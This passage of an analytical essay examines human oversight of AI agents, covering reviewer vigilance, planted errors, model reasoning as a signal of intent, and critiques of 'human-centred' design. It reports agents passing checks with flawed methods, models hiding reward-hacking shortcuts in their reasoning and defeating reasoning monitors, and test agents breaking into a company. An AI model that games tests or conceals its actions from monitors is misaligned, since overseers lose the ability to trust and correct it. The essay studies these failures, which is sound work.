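- giving the job to people with the right expertise, who don't benefit from approving the work and don't have to meet output targets

Some of these have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and they cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. If managers measure the time spent on each review, a reviewer can also leave the window open and do something else.

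The paper supports its argument with a review of other people's research. Its evidence about agents is still thin, and some of it is users' own reports that they struggled to stay engaged. Anthropic's data on Claude Code only partly fit the argument, because experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted more often.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow its plan as it runs. I find this convincing for an agent that issues refunds, but less so for one that works on a separate copy of some code, which a programmer can inspect later.

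### Watching the fly instead of the agent

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports observations from a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. It did not, but its final figures were still within the permitted tolerance, so it would have passed a check of the output alone.

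When the scientists checked the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly. If nobody had known the correct answer, the scientists would have had no tolerance to check the result against.

Another task shows how someone can monitor an agent without being able to predict it. The agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo could check the agent's work this way because he had a good mental model of a walking fly, even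 though he had no reliable one of the agent.

Checking an agent's results against conditions that must hold seems to me a more promising way to supervise it than trying to learn its habits. An accountant, for example, knows that the two sides of a balance sheet must be equal, whatever steps the agent took. Passi and Singh similarly want developers to show users the few cues that would reveal a serious problem, rather than everything the agent does. They cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from east to west. The log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute.

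A person with a model of the subject won't catch every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The legs on Ryo's plot would still alternate, so the plot would look fine.

Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can see its actions clearly enough and have meaningful control over it. In the agents they have observed, developers focused on intervention, such as by adding pause buttons, and paid less attention to what users can know and see.

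Fieldwork like this can show that such failures happen and how people find them, but not how common they are. These scientists were testing the agents, so they probably looked harder for failures than most users would. Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. This is plausible and fits the older experiments, but they didn't measure it.

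### When less vigilance still means fewer errors

Fewer errors may get through as a machine becomes more reliable, even if people watch it less carefully. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs a day and gets 1 in 20 wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of its five daily errors, so one gets through. The developer then improves the AI until it gets only 1 in 500 wrong, and the reviewer, who now hardly ever sees an error, catches 40%. The AI makes 0.2 errors a day and 0.12 get through, which is about one every eight days instead of one every day.

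If the AI errs with probability p and the reviewer catches a share q of its errors, the rate of errors that get through is p(1 − q). This formula ignores correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes.

| AI's error rate | Errors a day | Share caught | Errors let through a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 in 100 | 3 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 | None | 0.2 |

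The last row shows that with the improved AI, fewer errors would get through even if the reviewer stopped checking. At the start, 1% of all outputs were errors that the reviewer missed, so once the AI's own error rate is below 1%, no loss of vigilance can make the total worse. The second row is more worrying because it shows that more errors get through than before if the AI improves only a little and the reviewer relaxes a lot.

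An experiment on visual search fits the encouraging case. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of cluttered bags. The searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In 1,000 pictures, that is about 35 missed tools in the first condition and three in the second, though three would still be too many for an airport if they were bombs.

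Having fewer errors get through is reassuring only if the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. In the example, errors that get through are about one-eighth as common, so the change does more harm than good if each does more than about eight times as much damage. Suppose the refund agent used to overpay customers by $20, and its rarer errors now involve following a fraudster's instructions, at an average cost of $5,000. The expected loss from errors that get through rises from $20 a day to $600. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records were also rare and serious.

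This reassurance also no longer holds if the company gives the better AI more work. At a little over 830 outputs a day, as many errors get through as at the start. Counting errors also leaves out Bainbridge's hardest case, in which the system fails completely and a person has to take over. Reviewers who have let few errors through may still be unable to do the job themselves.

### The price of vigilance

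A company that fears rare, serious errors may pay people to stay vigilant. The Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an economic model by two of its researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep reviewers checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

The reason is that most of a reviewer's results come from the AI. Suppose that checking an output carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents, and catches 80% of errors. The company can't see how hard anyone is checking, so it pays a bonus B for each output that turns out to be correct. Checking raises the chance of getting the bonus by 0.8p, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

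B × 0.8p ≥ $0.10, or B ≥ $0.125/p

The minimum bonus rises from $2.50 when the AI gets 1 in 20 outputs wrong to $62.50 when it gets 1 in 500 wrong. At 100 outputs a day, that raises the company's daily bill from about $250 to about $6,250, nearly all of it for answers that would have been right anyway.

A company facing this cost might delay adopting the AI, use it unchecked, or deliberately choose a worse one that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon prefer an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, since reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks it does badly. A mental model of where the AI fails would therefore save money as well as reduce errors.

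Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved more generally that if bonuses depend only on how many outputs are correct, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, however the bonuses are designed. They propose planting errors in the outputs. In the example, the company could put a known error in one output in 20 and pay $2.50 for each one the reviewer catches. The reviewer would catch about four of the five planted errors a day and earn about $10, however good the AI became.

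Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security may offer a way round this, as its scanners insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags, then immediately reveal the test to the screener. The retailer's software would also have to block any planted refund that a supervisor approved, or the test would cost real money. The planted errors need to look like the AI's natural ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

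These results come from mathematical models of workers who care only about pay and effort, and nobody has yet shown that real reviewers behave this way. Many pilots and doctors check things because they would be horrified to hurt someone. Yin and colleagues' model also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the company could fine the reviewer $62.50 for each missed error, it could get the same vigilance for about $12.50 a day in extra wages. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a licence works somewhat like a fine.

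### Written reasoning as a display of intent

Billings wanted each part of a system to know what the others were trying to do. People can tell an agent their intent in ordinary language, but it isn't obvious how much to tell it. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued about this. A short prompt left the agent to choose the method, possibly a bad one, but a long prompt spelled out so much of the method that they had already done much of the thinking themselves. One of them worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test.

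The agent also has to convey its intent to people. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which looks very much like the display Billings hoped for. A log of payments would show only one more $15 refund, but the refund agent might write that the photograph shows an intact mug, that the customer is probably lying, and that it will pay anyway because the queue is long.

This reasoning can reveal things that actions don't. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Google's documents on that model, quotes a passage in which Argon rejected the idea of hijacking a compiler because it would then become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Anyone watching only its actions would have seen good behaviour and missed the rather discouraging motive.

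An autopilot's mode display normally reads from the system that flies the aircraft. A model's written reasoning is less closely tied to what the model does, and training can weaken the tie further. Google discovered this by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google used a penalty to discourage the model from getting good scores without doing the task properly, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The penalty was also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

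According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat those signs as a count of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The problem was getting worse, but a supervisor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that it was more than half solved.

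The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because in a comparable run without it the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. But this was a small run that didn't feed into any released model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often Argon itself leaves things out. They also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Training made certain words less likely, and a model can stop writing them without planning to hide what it is doing, though the result for a supervisor is much the same.

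The reasoning was still useful at the end of the run, when it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, but even at the beginning it left out one in nine. So a suspicious passage is good evidence of a problem, but a clean one is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Passi and Singh are more sceptical and consider written reasoning a poor substitute for reliable records. They treat it as an explanation produced after the fact, and I think they are right about that kind of text. Reasoning that a model needs in order to solve a problem is harder to fake. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but becomes worse at hard tasks when it does. This gives some protection, but an agent can do harm without much reasoning, for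 example by sending an address to the wrong person.

This protection may not last. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. Honest reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. For the refund agent, that means checking what it wrote about the mug against the photograph and the payment.

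## What "human-centred" means and whether it is the right standard

Billings used "human-centred" for machines that operators could command, monitor and understand. By 1995 the word was fashionable, and other engineers were using it for quite different aims. Sheridan (1995), in *Human centered automation*, asked whether the phrase was an oxymoron or common sense. He pointed out that designers were making the person a monitor, supervisor and emergency backup, and that people may do these jobs badly. A machine could therefore be designed around a person and still give that person work that people may do badly.

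### Ten meanings of one phrase

In a 2002 book, Sheridan distinguished ten meanings of "human-centred" and raised an objection to each. The table paraphrases the list as it appears in the Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020).

| What "human-centred" can mean | Sheridan's objection |
|---|---|
| Give people the tasks that suit them and machines the rest | Nobody agrees on how to do this |
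| Make the operator a supervisor of automatic systems | For many tasks, direct manual control may work best |
| Keep the operator in the decision and control loop | People can't keep up with anything that needs correcting more than about once a second |
| Keep the operator as the final authority | This isn't always safest, and in many systems people aren't trustworthy enough |
| Make the job easier, more enjoyable or more satisfying | This is fine only if the whole system still performs well |
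| Empower the operator | The operator may feel more powerful without being so |
| Support the operator's trust | Too much trust and too little both cause serious problems |
| Tell operators everything they might want to know | They will drown in it |
| Minimise human error and variation | A good system tolerates some error |
| Find the best combination of human and automatic control, given explicit objectives | Designers seldom have explicit objectives |

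The objection about speed is weaker than it seems, because a person who can't make ten corrections a second can still decide beforehand what the machine should do. The last objection is more serious, because a designer who can't say what the system is for has no way to judge which combination is best.

Sheridan also sat on the panel that wrote *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of air traffic control. The study identified 18 meanings of "human-centred", including most of Billings's principles, and warned that these innocent-looking aims could conflict with one another.

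Keeping the operator in the loop and minimising human error, for instance, can require opposite designs. Early reactor engineers agreed that some safety operations after a loss of coolant had to be fully automatic, because an operator under stress was too slow and unreliable. The industry later made it standard practice to automate any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event, while the operator only watches. A designer who wants to keep the operator in the loop would provide a switch that can hold back the emergency cooling, whereas one who wants to minimise error would disable any such switch for those ten minutes.

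The Apollo missions are a good argument for the switch. Ground controllers several times had to "fool the computer" with nonstandard instructions to work around bugs and failures. Software that rejected every nonstandard instruction would have prevented some mistakes, but also these workarounds.

The reactor engineers knew how to recognise a loss of coolant and respond to it, and they had little time. Nobody had foreseen the Apollo bugs. So the choice depends on how well engineers understand the emergency and how fast someone has to respond. The retailer might reasonably use both designs in one refund agent, with a daily payment limit that no supervisor can lift in a hurry and a way for supervisors to depart from the usual procedure when it doesn't fit a case.

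The answer to Sheridan's question is therefore that "human-centred" is common sense as a list of things to ask about a design. It can't serve as a specification, because two engineers could both follow it and build machines with opposite designs.

### Fully autonomous machines

Billings defined human-centred automation to exclude fully autonomous systems. This could mean that the principles don't apply to such systems, or that they are a reason against building them.

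An automatic gearbox fits the first reading. It changes gear without the driver's approval, the driver isn't responsible for how well it does so, and nobody thinks this violates a principle. The National Research Council panel leaned towards the second reading. It thought human-centred automation seemed to rule out complete autonomy in complex thinking tasks, because the operator would lose command of basic decisions. Its example was a system that relieved air traffic controllers of responsibility for keeping aircraft apart.

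The definition alone can't support that conclusion, just as a definition of vegetarian cooking that excludes beef stew doesn't show that anyone should stop making stew. The second reading needs a separate reason for wanting a person in command.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users cede control. It describes five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between set paths, then which tools to run, then whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The researchers judged how the risks and benefits for each of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change with the level. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They also cite a false alarm in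 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

The claim that ceding more control to a system increases risk is false as a general rule. Reactor engineers reduced risk by taking control away from operators, but they had fixed the reactor's response in advance. The claim is much more plausible for a system that invents its own actions, the kind Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid.

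A bigger difficulty is deciding which systems those are. The paper's text defines an agent as fully autonomous if it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels requires only that the agent can write and run new code. By the table, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous even if it works on an isolated computer while a programmer watches. A refund agent that can't write code counts as less autonomous, even if it pays out money all night with nobody responsible for it. Yet the refund agent is much closer to what Billings excluded, because Billings cared about whether a responsible person was in command, while the table ranks agents by what they can do.

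The evidence is also rather weak. The researchers reviewed research papers, marketing material and news reports, and didn't measure harm at any level of autonomy. They judged that some benefits, including how much an agent helps, also grow with autonomy. Their position is still defensible if agents one level down provide nearly all of that help, but they didn't test this.

Events since then have strengthened their case on security. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents broke into 17 months later. But OpenAI had meant those agents to stay within constraints. A developer can evidently unintentionally build agents that act beyond their limits, so a ban on developing them would work only as well as the barriers around permitted agents.

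The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats automation as something designers apply to specific tasks, not to the aircraft itself. An automatic gearbox, for example, is autonomous at one task in a car that somebody drives. Billings's principles give no reason to object to this, but together with his premise that somebody must answer for the flight, they do count against an aircraft that nobody commands. Pritchett asked whether anyone clears an aircraft for take-off by telling it to do whatever it wants, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*.

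Driverless taxis are a borderline case because they have no driver, but a company chooses where they run, can withdraw them and has to answer for crashes. Whether that gives the company enough command probably depends on how quickly it can find out that something is wrong.

### Whose interests count

Billings could write about "the human" without saying which one because pilots and passengers share an aircraft and want much the same thing from it. In most other work, a system's operator isn't the person it can hurt.

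Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) is a painful example. The government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't supply better evidence, it often spread their annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefit for the other 13. Averaging gives 13,000/26 = $500 a fortnight, so they seem to have concealed $500 in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight and bills them 13 × $200 = $2,600, although they owe nothing.

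Under Robodebt, recipients had to find missing payslips, some of them years old, that officials used to request from employers. The department spent fewer staff hours on each debt, and ministers expected large savings. Some frontline staff warned their managers that the debts were false. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme crude and cruel.

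A designer could have made Robodebt more human-centred for the officials by giving them clearer screens and a lighter workload, without changing the averaging. The National Research Council panel had noted that what most satisfies the operator may not most satisfy the management, the customer or the public.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a machine learning system might well make fewer false accusations, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose an office checks 10,000 claims, of which 500 are overpaid. On a strict setting, the system flags 400 of the overpaid claims and 950 of the correct ones. On a lenient setting, it flags 250 overpaid claims and 95 correct ones. The strict setting finds 150 more overpayments but puts 855 more people whose claims were correct under investigation. If each check takes 20 minutes, caseworkers also spend 450 hours on checks instead of 115.

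Taxpayers may prefer the strict setting, while honest claimants and busy caseworkers have reason to prefer the lenient one. If the office then lightened the caseworkers' load by automatically suspending payments on flagged claims, the caseworkers' interests would conflict with the claimants'. Interviewing users and giving them an override button doesn't show which arrangement is right.

The panel also observed that planners of large systems often focus on one or two aims that are easy to measure and ignore others that may matter more. A benefits office can count the money it recovers every week, but it is much harder to measure the harm to a family living without income while it looks for old payslips, so somebody has to argue for including that harm.

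*Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* (Martin, Kivinen and colleagues, 1991) proposes a wider standard, in which designers consider the organisation, the economy and the culture as well as the operator. This takes more people into account, but it doesn't establish whose interests should come first. A benefits system would be better if the office had to state who gains and who loses from each setting, and kept paying people while they contested a decision.

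### Whether a tool can be neutral

Outside engineering, people are more likely to know human-centred design as a method for making apps and websites. It grew out of work in the early 1980s by Don Norman's group at the University of California, San Diego. Designers study what users need, build a prototype, test it and revise it. *The Meaning of 'Good Design' in the Age of Smart Automation* (Hernández-Ramírez, 2020) argues that this method treats technology as a neutral instrument. Designers find out what people want to do, help them do it, and assume that a product that meets a genuine need must be good.

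In early tests of a hypothetical chatbot for lonely people, users say they want someone to talk to at night, so the designers make it warm and quick to reply. Each round of testing improves its ratings. A year later, some users have stopped phoning their friends. The designers responded to a real need at every step but never asked whether the product would change what its users needed.

Making a product easy to use can also hide things its users would care about. Hernández-Ramírez cites Tesler's law, a designers' rule that simplifying a system for its user moves the complexity somewhere else. A chatbot user sees a single text box, while the company may be storing years of their intimate conversations. A settings page that explained this properly would do badly in a usability test.

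A defender of the method can reply that these designers applied it badly. They could have followed users for a year instead of an hour and talked to their friends as well. The charge of neutrality also fits product design better than cockpit design. Billings worried that dependable warning devices had changed how crews behaved, and Cooley thought design software changed what engineers could learn.

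The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A longer study might show that users phone their friends less and feel less lonely, but more testing could not establish whether that is an improvement. Judging that requires a view about what friendship is worth. Hernández-Ramírez wants designers to think about what a good life is, but admits that the principles proposed in the paper are rough sketches.

That remedy is also risky, because users never asked an app company to decide how they should live. A designer who made the chatbot colder for people's own good would be imposing one view of friendship on all users. A more modest remedy would be to show users how their habits have changed and let them set a limit.

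### Which human

Ryan's criticism concerns the word "human" itself. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2025) counted more than 1,600 academic texts that use a "human-centred AI" approach, and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. He examined 20 of these texts using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault argued that "man" was a fairly recent invention that might one day disappear. He meant a way of thinking about ourselves as both the student and the object of knowledge, not the species.

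Many advocates of human-centred AI want it to augment people, or even to merge human and machine intelligence. Ryan points out that they can't easily use "the human" as a fixed guide for a technology meant to change what humans are. People who can't or won't augment themselves might also be valued less. For example, a school that assumed every pupil had an AI tutor might regard a pupil without one as slow.

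Ryan also doubts the complaint that AI developers have neglected humans in favour of machines. Nobody calls themselves "machine-centred", and developers who pursue technical progress have human aims too. Critics who call these developers' values less human need to say which values are truly human, and people have often used such accounts to treat outsiders as inferior. Shneiderman wants high automation together with high human control. He has called for a second Copernican revolution that would put humans at the centre of AI, though Ryan notes that the original is famous for removing them from the centre.

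Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, suggest a way to keep the phrase "human-centred". They draw on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to argue for a broader idea of the human that includes vulnerability and the capacity to begin something new. A benefits office that took vulnerability seriously would design for the claimant who is ill and frightened and has lost their payslips, as well as for the one who fills in every form correctly.

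Engineers can reply more simply that Billings didn't need a theory of human nature to say that a pilot can read only so many dials. Experiments can correct claims like that, which are about what people in a particular job can do. Ryan's criticism has little force against a rule about cockpit displays, but much more against a company or government that says its AI serves "human values" without saying whose.

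### Human work inside the machine

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, thinks the label is empty for a different reason. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred because it always depends on human thinking. People write the programs, produce the training data and, often for very low pay, label examples and correct outputs. Guest compares this to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" operated by a person hidden in its cabinet.

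Guest therefore redefines AI as a relationship between people and an artefact that seems to do some of their mental work. By this definition an abacus can be AI. What matters is how the relationship affects human thinking, and Guest sorts the effects into three kinds:

- enhancement, which is beneficial, as when someone learns to calculate with an abacus and gets better at mental arithmetic
- replacement, which is neutral, as when an adult who can already add uses a calculator
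- displacement, which is harmful, as when a child uses a calculator instead of learning to add

The two calculator cases are the best part of the scheme because the machine is identical in both. A buyer cannot tell whether a calculator is human-centred without knowing who will use it and what those users already know.

Guest's other classifications are less convincing. In 1931, Mary Smith woke dockers in Limehouse, London, by firing a peashooter, presumably at their windows. Guest classifies the alarm clock that took over this job as a neutral replacement, but the electronic computers that took over from human computers, many of them women, as harmful displacement. Human computing certainly took far more skill than waking dockers, but both machines took over paid work. The alarm clock looks neutral mainly because Guest considers the sleeper and not Smith. The scheme needs a separate entry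 for each person affected, because the same machine can affect people differently.

Guest also classes every use of language models for essays, image generators for art and chatbots for company as displacement. The calculator example suggests that this is too hasty a judgement. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI assistant for explanations scored much higher on the later quiz than those who left the work to it. Guest's method ought to record that sort of difference, and a single label for the assistant would hide it.

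Advocates of human-centred design can fairly answer that the term is supposed to describe what people get to do and how the work affects them, and that it never meant only that people are involved. A sweatshop, for example, involves many people but is not designed around their needs.

Guest is right, though, that the humans in "human-centred" are usually users. A company could give its customers an excellent chatbot, with clear explanations and a stop button, while contractors spent their days reading violent text to train its filters. The product would do well on the usual checklists, because they don't cover the contractors.

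### Counterparts, and whether they have interests

Human-centred design has mostly assumed that the machine is a tool. In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl expect automation to change from a tool that people control into a counterpart they are in dialogue with. They argue that existing frameworks don't describe this relationship well, because most are about performance or assume that the user manipulates the machine directly.

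The retailer's agent already behaves a little like this. Unlike a saw, it may ask why a supervisor wants to refuse a refund, suggest a voucher instead, or decline to send a misleading email. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that an agent becomes more like an artificial worker than a tool as its autonomy increases, though they doubt that AI agents have the beliefs and desires that philosophers usually require for real agency.

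Humans can command a machine even if it isn't a tool, just as a ship's captain commands a crew who ask questions, object and know things the captain doesn't. But the supervisor needs different skills. Briefing an agent, judging its objections and noticing when it is too agreeable are closer to managing people than to working a lathe. The comparison with a crew has limits, since a sailor can be punished or sacked and has a reputation to protect, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI refund agent.

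A harder problem is that a standard that considers only humans would leave out somebody affected by the design if AI systems could have interests of their own. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark creative writing or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

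Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. He called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because, he says, models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

Suleyman's point about control could be right even if he is wrong about consciousness. But it applies more to how a company trains its models than to a rule about how customers treat them. Anthropic could enforce the ban without telling a model anything about its own welfare, although a model trained on later news would probably come across the ban. The ban also does very little harm if the models turn out to feel nothing, since few people have a good reason to be cruel to a chatbot for hours.

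Something can have interests and still be under human command. A farmer directs a plough horse and answers for the damage it does, but the law forbids the farmer to beat it for fun. If AI models turned out to matter in something like this way, people could still direct and stop them, but "human-centred" would no longer cover everything a designer owed to those affected. Developers would also have to justify some of their current safety measures as fair to the models, which they don't have to do now. These measures include deliberately misleading models about whether a situation is real and retraining them when they misbehave.
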